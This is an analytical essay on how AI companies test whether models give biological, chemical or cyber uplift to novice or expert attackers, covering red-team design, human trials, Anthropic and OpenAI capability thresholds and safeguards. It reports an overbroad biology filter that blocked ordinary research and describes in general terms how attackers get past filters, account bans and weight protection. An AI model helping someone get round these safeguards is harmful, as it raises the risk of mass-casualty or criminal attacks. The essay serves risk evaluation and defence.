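Red-team exercises usually use experts as testers. A review of earlier exercises, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), sorts testers into expert red-teamers, domain experts and crowdworkers. It lists about a dozen exercises with either kind of expert and only a few with crowdworkers. Crowdworkers are not a good substitute for novices either, unless the organisers select them to resemble an attacker.

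Experts are useful in a red-team exercise because they know which answers would be dangerous and can try approaches that no standard test includes. If an expert gets a correct answer to a dangerous question even once, the company knows its model can produce one. But the company doesn't know whether a novice would ask that question, understand the answer or notice if it were wrong.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of well-put technical questions and gives useless answers to badly put ones. An expert who puts every question well gets a correct answer 90% of the time. A novice who puts 40% of questions well, and can act on half of the correct answers, gets useful help only 18% of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why models scored so well on biology tests but helped novices so little in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical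 language, whereas a novice may not know the terms or which follow-up question to ask.

An expert tester can also underestimate the danger by dismissing an answer as elementary when a beginner would need it to get started. The novices in RAND's trial gained most at the first steps, which an expert would probably not think to ask about.

### What short trials of novices miss

Replacing the experts with novices can cause the opposite error. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Their participants could practise only during sessions, and their use of the models ranged from hardly any to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Attackers can practise for months, and those who dislike working with AI can choose another method.

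Small trials are also likely to miss rare successes. The Los Alamos paper *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests putting at least 100 people in the group with AI to detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. Even a group of 100 has a 37% chance of having no successes.

Rare successes matter because attackers can share them. Suppose one novice in 500 would find a way to make a model complete a certain attack. In a trial with 75 people in its AI group, about as many as Active Site had, there is an 86% chance that nobody would succeed. But among 1,000 would-be attackers on a forum, there is an 86% chance that at least one would find the method. If that person turns it into a program, as the developers of Cairn and ARTEX did with their methods, the others don't need to find it themselves.

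A company can reduce this error by giving novices weeks of practice, letting some work in teams, and having them use a tool that experts have built. It should separate the results by condition so that it can tell what AI contributed in each.

### Four tests and the gaps between them

Testing both experts and novices is more useful than testing either group alone. A company can give the same task to an expert with the model, a novice with the model, the model alone (answering questions about the task without tools or human guidance), and an agent that receives only a goal. Experts and novices without the model provide the baseline.

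| Much better result | Much worse result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Novice with the model | The novice can't get the model's knowledge out of it, or can't use it |
| Expert with the model | Novice with the model | Success still depends on the person's skill |
| Agent with a goal | Novice with the model | The novice would do better to delegate |
| Expert with the model | Model alone | The expert asks better questions or corrects errors |
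| Agent with a goal | Model alone | Acting, reading the result and trying again makes up for gaps in knowledge |
| Expert with the model | Agent with a goal | Some step still needs human judgement, which an expert might build into a tool |

If novices using the model do better than the model alone, they may be finding useful sources or comparing several models' answers. They may also have found the test questions online, as a few participants in the computer-based biology study did.

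Suppose the model alone answers 70% of questions about an attack correctly. Experts with the model complete the attack 75% of the time, novices with it 15%, and an agent 10%. The model can supply most of the necessary knowledge, but the novices and the agent usually can't turn it into a finished attack. The main danger is then an expert who attacks directly or builds a tool for others. If the agent's success rate rose to 70%, the novices' 15% would understate what they could do, because anyone able to start the agent could get its result.

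RAND's two studies are the closest real example, but Sperisen and colleagues tested their agent with newer models than the novices had, so the difference between the agent's and the novices' results doesn't measure the effect of delegation alone. A company should keep the model, task, safeguards and budget the same across its tests wherever it can. This is only partly possible for laboratory work, because the agent can't do the physical steps.

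### A rule for deciding whether uplift is material

Even a well-designed test can end in an argument about whether the uplift it found is large enough to matter. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, propose settling this in advance in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They specify who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the test covers, and how large an improvement must be to count as "material".

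The study tested the framework on an Amazon model before its release. Of the more than 7,000 people invited, 527 produced usable plans for fictional attacks in one of the four fields. Each participant received a target, a budget and a page about the attacker's life and motives. The study distinguished generative uplift, which is help with making a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, which is help with improving an existing plan.

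| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Planned with internet search | Revised the plan with the model |
| Control only | Planned with internet search | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Planned with the model | Did not take part |

Gupta and colleagues measured generative uplift by comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the two other groups, and revisionist uplift by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counted as material only if at least one rating rose by 10% or more of its scale in both comparisons and both increases were statistically significant.

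Only the radiological field met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further not to give the kinds of help involved, updated its content filter and tested again. In the new test, the model no longer exceeded the limit.

The study also shows why expert opinion of a model's output can mislead. The researchers set a separate limit for expert-level instruction, which the model would exceed if at least 10% of sampled cases reached that level. Between 19% and 69% of cases did so in each of the four fields, but the novices' plans improved materially in only one field. A company that relied on this measure would have found the same problem in all four.

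The framework's main strength is that nobody can move the limit after seeing the data. But several of its rules could hide a real danger:

- A 10% rise on a scale from 0% to 100% means ten percentage points. If experts thought that the model raised a plan's chance of success from 1% to 8%, this eightfold increase would not count.
- Uplift must appear in both comparisons, so a model that greatly helped people to start a plan but not to revise one would pass. In at least one field the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions.
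- For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. This excludes the lone actor with a life science degree, although science graduates account for most of the added risk in Righetti's model.

The revisionist measure may overstate how much the model helped. The crossover group got the model on the second day, but it also had four more hours to work on its plans, and some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. Another group that revised its plans without the model would have separated the two effects. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings of their chances of success are expert guesses.

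### Trials that outlast the models they test

Human trials are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, wrote in an essay for METR that it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people's full attention for more than a year. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

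Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can organise a large trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The virology test on which o3 outscored most experts cost an estimated $0.4 million, and another well-known biology benchmark cost $2.9 million. Models beat most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark's cost per year of useful life may be close to a trial's. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, the RAND edition of their interviews with researchers, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe solutions that could reduce the work of organising a trial, including standard libraries of tasks.

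Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies can apply to every model. Suppose models that score 60% on a benchmark give novices a gain of 2 percentage points in one trial, and models that score 80% give a gain of 15 points in the next. A company whose new model scores 78% should then prepare for a gain closer to 15 points than to 2, even though the model has not been tested with novices. Two trials would be weak evidence for this estimate, but still better than a benchmark score without any trials.

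The proposal depends on being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it doesn't work for open-weight models. Righetti accepts that the proposal also fails if intolerable harm could occur between trials. Companies should therefore build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to develop.

Six months may already be too long for cyberattacks. By the time RAND published its trial of novices with chatbots, in May 2026, a publicly available agent could solve every challenge in it. For attacks carried out entirely on computers, a company can run an agent test for every release and keep human trials for questions that agent tests can't answer, such as whether a novice would know what to do with stolen files. Righetti also points out that trials of expert teams will be harder to run than trials of novices, because experts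 are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company plans to sell a general-purpose assistant that can write code and run it on the company's servers with internet access. The company will keep the model's parameters private. Its staff choose three profiles: the extortionist, the lone actor with a science degree, and a programmer who wants to build an attack tool and rent it to people without technical skill. The programmer represents experts who package their methods for novices.

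| Choice | Extortionist | Lone actor with a science degree | Programmer who rents out a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the attacker | 60 office workers, half with the assistant | 60 life science graduates, half with the assistant | Four programmers, then ten office workers who use their tool |
| Practice beforehand | Two weeks of everyday use | Two weeks of everyday use | Daily use of AI agents at work |
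| Time and computing budget | Three days; $1,000 each | Five days; $1,000 each | Two weeks; $5,000 in total |
| Comparison | The internet and AI tools already on sale | The internet and AI tools already on sale | A tool built on an open-weight model |
| Success | Copying marked files from a simulated clinic | A plan for a harmless laboratory project that experts judge workable | Office workers copy the marked files with the tool |
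| Partial progress | Steps completed | Serious errors left in the plan | Days until the company's monitoring blocks the tool |

Before these trials, the company runs two quicker tests with the safeguards off. In one, it gives the assistant a goal and lets it attack the simulated clinic 20 times, which costs no more than $20,000 at $1,000 a run. In the other, the assistant answers questions about planning and correcting laboratory work, for which the company already has experts' scores. The human trials take place with the safeguards on, because customers will use the assistant that way. The staff write down the consequences of each result before anyone starts.

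| Test | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant given only a goal | At least one attack succeeds | No release until the office workers' trial is complete |
| Assistant alone on laboratory questions | It outscores the experts | No release until the graduates' trial is complete |
| Office workers with the assistant | At least six more of the 30 succeed than in the comparison group | Release without code execution; fix and retest |
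| Programmers' tool | At least three of the ten users succeed, and more than with the open-weight tool | Code execution only for customers whose identity the company has checked |
| Graduates with the assistant | At least six more of the 30 produce workable plans than in the comparison group | Stronger biology filters before release |

Only the office workers' trial would change the main decision of whether to sell code execution to everyone. A successful attack in the goal-only test would not change it, because the safeguards might still stop a customer who tried the same thing. If the company intended to publish the model's parameters, however, such an attack should stop the release, since attackers could remove the safeguards.

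A limit of six people in 30, or 20 percentage points, would catch a large effect. If the assistant raised the success rate from 5% to 40%, the trial would reach the limit more than nine times in ten. But if it raised the rate from 5% to 15%, the trial would reach the limit only about one time in seven, even though the success rate had tripled. The company should also look at how far people got and what stopped them. If ten office workers failed only because they misread the assistant's final message, a small change to the product could let them succeed.

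The company could run a comparable laboratory trial only after release, perhaps by joining one of the six-monthly trials that Righetti proposes. Until then, it would have to rely on its filters and on what the graduates' plans revealed. The comparison group is a harder problem, because if 12 office workers in each group copied the files, the assistant would have added nothing to what customers can already buy. The rule would then allow the release even though 40% of untrained people could now steal a clinic's files.

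## Thresholds, safeguards and the choice of which attacker to put first

AI companies also set capability thresholds that apply to every model they build. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will protect a model more strongly. Companies mention an attacker in most thresholds, because whether a model can help make a biological weapon depends on whom it is helping.

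### The attackers in two companies' policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist.

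OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels, High and Critical, and applies them to cyberattacks as well as weapons. OpenAI published this version in April 2025 and does not seem to have replaced it. In a separate document about its legal duties, released in May 2026, the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model can do | Compared with |
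|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
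| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without human intervention | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Existing bottlenecks |
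| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not stated | Attack well-protected targets in new ways, given only a goal | Not stated |

Both companies' lower biological thresholds cover the lone actor with a life science degree and exclude someone with no technical training. A software engineer with a mathematics degree has the background that Anthropic describes but probably lacks the relevant background that OpenAI requires. Anthropic's lower threshold also requires the model to help with both making and deploying a weapon, so a model that could only guide a graduate through the laboratory work might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

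OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe the target instead of the attacker. This makes some sense when people delegate attacks to an agent, because the user's skill matters much less. But OpenAI's examples of High capability are automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and the automated discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model that could only break into badly protected clinics might not count as High, even if many novices used it.

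That gap exists partly because OpenAI reserves the framework for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has other measures for lesser harms. If each break-in cost a clinic $100,000, attackers would need two million of them to do $200 billion in damage. So the clinic's manager can't take much comfort from a rating below High. Anthropic reports its tests of hacking ability separately from the thresholds in its policy, so its biological ratings don't help the manager either.

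### What the baseline counts

OpenAI's lower biological threshold counts all the help AI has given since 2021, whereas comparing a new model with those already on the market could miss a series of small gains.

Suppose a science graduate had a 1% chance of completing a task with the tools of 2021, and four successive models raised that chance to 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A company that strengthens its safeguards whenever uplift reaches two percentage points would act from the second model onwards if it measured uplift against the 2021 baseline. If it compared each model with the previous one, it would never act, even though the graduate's chance had risen fivefold.

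A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. Once one model reaches the threshold, nearly every later model will also reach it, so the threshold no longer helps a company tell a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A 2021 baseline also gets harder to test each year, because researchers can't easily find people whose search engines and habits haven't changed since then. The company therefore has to estimate what such a person could have done.

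A baseline of existing models should count only the help an attacker can get from them. If an older commercial model could give the relevant information but reliably refuses to, a novice doesn't have that help, and the company shouldn't subtract it when working out what the new model adds. An expert who can get round the older model's safeguards may already have it, so the same new model could add a lot for a novice and very little for an expert.

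The choice of baseline can also determine whether a company releases a model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's previous policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The argument for the change is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But a second model gives attackers another set of safeguards to test for weaknesses, and two companies could each use the other's release to justify their own next one.

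Anthropic has a similar worry about competitors. Its policy now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to meet those recommendations alone. It reasons that if one careful developer pauses, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

### Recent decisions about biological weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic based this judgement mostly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

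Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, gives the fuller reasoning. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached the lower threshold, so it treated the model as having done so as a precaution. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Neither these scores nor any trial has shown that a graduate with the model could produce a weapon. Anthropic therefore acted before it had proof, as Righetti recommends.

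Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the higher threshold because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, estimated its own accuracy unreliably, and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No biology or chemistry expert gave it the top score, which was reserved for help comparable to that of a world-leading specialist.

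In a less reassuring exercise, Anthropic's partner, Frontier Design Group, gave five teams of biologists and AI specialists 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three teams had general microbiologists, and the other two included plant disease specialists. Those two teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

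If AI can make a generalist's plan look like a specialist's, it has partly replaced the specialist. However, five teams are too few to measure the remaining gap, and nobody tested the plans. The specialists also noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed, and a team building a weapon would have to get many such details right.

Anthropic reached the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of two new planning exercises with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the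 model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that had little to do with the problem and overrating minor variations on existing work.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the higher threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. He doubts that Anthropic's method would give advance warning if someone found a way round the models' characteristic failures. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, finds that most of Anthropic's case depends on what the model failed to do in exercises with people. Such failures are weak evidence of safety if a more skilled user or a better way of organising the work could have avoided them. Amazon's rule for judging uplift had faults, but it set a number before the test, so outsiders could check whether the model had passed.

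### A change to the higher threshold

Anthropic revised its higher biological threshold on 26 May 2026, saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" develop new weapons, while the new one covers only models that can replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach and considers the change a weakening of the policy.

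The change may have affected a decision almost immediately. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such uplift might well have met the threshold under the old wording.

The new wording is reasonable. Almost any good research assistant saves a well-funded team some time, so a threshold that covers all significant help might apply to many models that change the danger very little. If such teams are held back by a lack of top experts, a company should test whether its model can replace those experts. But this makes the threshold depend on one view of what holds the teams back. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario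 but objects to making it the only one. A model could also increase the danger by letting a team of average scientists test far more ideas, even if it never matched a leading specialist's judgement.

Anthropic kept its protections under the revised wording. It gave Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 extra biological safeguards even though it had judged all of them below the higher threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies already make many decisions in this grey area, and proposes warning levels based on which bottlenecks a model has weakened. A company might then strengthen one safeguard when a model becomes good at finding faults in experiments and another when it can plan a whole project. Outsiders would at least know why the company had acted.

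Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models and safeguards together as of 15 July. The investment site Webull reports that Anthropic rated the risks from known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones. The assessed risk from known weapons seems to have risen during the year. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes it as "very low but not negligible". By September, with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described it as "low, but still not negligible".

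In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The framework commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. That is consistent with the framework if those rules were the adequate safeguards, but OpenAI did not say that they were.

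### Choosing safeguards for an attacker

Once a company has decided which attackers its model could help, it must choose safeguards that would stop them. The attackers in the table range from an impatient novice to a patient, funded team.

| Safeguard | Impatient novice | Patient, funded team |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and delays | May give up after a few attempts | Can keep trying for months |
| Account bans | Loses access and may not come back | Can open other accounts or steal access |
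| Identity checks for less restricted models | Usually has no institution to vouch for them | May work at a real institution |
| Filters that also block ordinary-looking research | Add little, since crude requests already stand out | Make it harder to disguise the work |
| Protection of the model's weights (its parameters) | Matters if a thief publishes the model | Stops the team from running the model without safeguards |

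Suppose each dangerous request has a 2% chance of getting past a filter, and each failed request has a 5% chance of making the company close the account. A novice who gives up after five tries has about a 9% chance of getting an answer. Someone who never gives up but has only one account has a 29% chance, because the company will probably close the account first. An equally persistent team with ten accounts has a 97% chance.

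Making the company's filter ten times as hard to get past would cut the team's chance to about 32%. Friction and bans therefore work quite well against people who lack patience or accounts, but a company worried about teams needs much better filters. The calculation also assumes that one answer is enough. An attacker who needs help with dozens of steps has to get past the filter repeatedly, which gives the company more chances to notice, unless the attacker finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards every time.

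Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. For models at the lower threshold, the company recommends that developers show that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This requires safeguards that are hard to bypass reliably and precautions against opportunistic theft. At the higher threshold, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to succeed. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights, but it recommends that level for the industry and does not promise to reach it alone.

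An earlier change to the policy shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for models at the lower threshold did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that worked for everyone was more likely to cause this than theft. It also reasoned that only a few employees would be capable of stealing the model. This argument is sound if a thief keeps the model, but if a single employee published it, any novice could get a copy without safeguards.

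When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, it blocked almost all biology questions because it was concerned about skilled attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and cites an assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes. If novices had been the only concern, a much narrower filter might have been enough, because novices are less able to disguise their requests.

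The safeguards also hindered everyone else who had questions about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who need more access can apply for the less restricted version, Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same model as Fable, and that organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use it. Checking applicants should keep out nearly all novices, but it would do less to stop Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher, who has the backing of a genuine university laboratory.

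Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its Risk Report. It found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Threat modellers who concentrate on anonymous customers can easily overlook people who work for the company.

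### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights removes the safeguards that work best against impatient novices, because refusals, account bans and identity checks all depend on the developer controlling the model. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Protecting the weights from theft becomes pointless, and a funded team no longer has to steal a model to run one without supervision.

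The developer can still try to limit the model's abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still gained 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it would have gained without the removal.

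This is likely because hacking relies on general skills such as programming, reading error messages and planning, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. Removing knowledge might work better against threats that depend on rarer, more specific information. Even then, a skilled person could train a published model on the missing material and share the result with novices. The nine or ten points might matter most when an attack is near the limit of what the model can do, and not at all when a novice attacks a clinic with no second check at login.

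Open-weight models also complicate the choice of baseline. As they improve, a company that compares its new model with what attackers already have will measure less and less uplift. It could then argue for weaker safeguards while novices are becoming more dangerous. A 2021 baseline would avoid that mistake, but it would lead the company to restrict help that anyone could get from a free model. Strict safeguards on the best commercial models are still useful because they delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. If that takes six months to a year, defenders have that long to install updates and fix the weaknesses they have found with the commercial models.

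After that, most of the protection is outside the model. For computer attacks, it is ordinary security practice, which the NCSC says would still prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. For biological attacks, it includes control of materials and equipment, and the checks companies make before selling synthetic DNA. Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, finds gaps in those checks and in American rules on risky research.

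### Whether novices or experts should come first

People who want to put novices first begin by pointing out how many there are. In Righetti's model, science graduates outnumber people with doctorates in laboratory biology by more than 100 to one. An intelligence service can partly monitor weapons programmes and the laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, but it cannot monitor 20 million graduates. Amodei argues that experts have a lot to lose because of their years of training and their careers. If he is right, novices are also harder to deter. Jia and colleagues warn against relying on inexperience to stop novices, as do Brent and McKelvey.

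This argument is already convincing for computer crime. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that even individuals acting alone can create threats that used to be beyond them. The users of Cairn probably could not have found and exploited their victims' weaknesses so easily by themselves.

The usual reply is that large numbers of hostile people have not produced mass-casualty weapons before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government was preoccupied with the idea of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Yet Hummel (2026) finds in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that terrorists experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality. Many of these groups had money, time and a strong motive, which suggests that they lacked something else, and a chatbot may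 not provide it.

That record is good evidence about the past, but it can't settle the dispute. If the groups failed because they lacked skill, AI could remove that barrier. If they failed because they preferred guns and bombs, which are simpler and more reliable, AI would have to make biological weapons easier than those before many of them switched. Hummel also allows that a "dystopian future" is possible.

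People who want to put expert attackers first point to the scale of the worst attacks. Suppose that an attack with a known agent would kill 10,000 people and one with a new agent would kill 10 million. A 10% yearly chance of the smaller attack and a 0.01% yearly chance of the larger one would each amount to 1,000 expected deaths a year. If only skilled teams could create the new agent, a slight increase in their chances of success could outweigh a large increase in novices' chances.

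Experts can also make better use of an imperfect model. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Some of its dose and yield figures were guesses, and its answers tended to be too optimistic until someone objected. The company's science fellows, who tried to plan an attack with the model, had to draw on their own expertise to ask useful questions, and their plans were still only marginally feasible. A novice would have been less able to ask those questions or catch the model's errors.

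The cases Anthropic has found support the same conclusion. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), the biological cases involved scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Gounder counts five such cases.

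Five cases are very little evidence, and research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases. A scientist's detailed requests are more likely to look serious than a novice's vague ones, so the company may have blocked many novices without finding anything worth reporting. Scientists can also do much of this work without AI, so their use of Claude doesn't show how much Claude helped. Supporters of putting novices first would add that the expected-harm calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of the larger attack were 0.0001%, the expected toll would be only 10 deaths a year, and the novices would matter far more.

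The two sides' arguments apply best to different threats. Anyone who protects small organisations from computer crime should put novices first, because AI tools already let people with little skill attack these organisations and skilled gangs seldom do. For new biological agents, experts should come first, since novices still lack most of what such a project requires. Attacks with known biological agents are the hardest case. The evidence favours starting with people who have some scientific training, because they far outnumber experts and can use a model's output better than complete beginners can.

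A company with a limited budget can also choose safeguards that work against several attackers. A filter that can stop a patient expert will usually stop a novice who asks for the same thing, whereas one built for clumsy requests may miss the expert. The stronger filter raises more false alarms, as the first months of Fable 5 showed, so it is easiest to justify in narrow fields such as virology. Monitoring for people who build attack tools can also protect against more than one kind of attacker, because catching one skilled programmer before they publish a program like ARTEX could stop more novices than banning novices one at a time. The weights of the most capable models need strong protection whichever attacker a company puts first, because a thief could use the weights to build a new weapon or give them to everyone.
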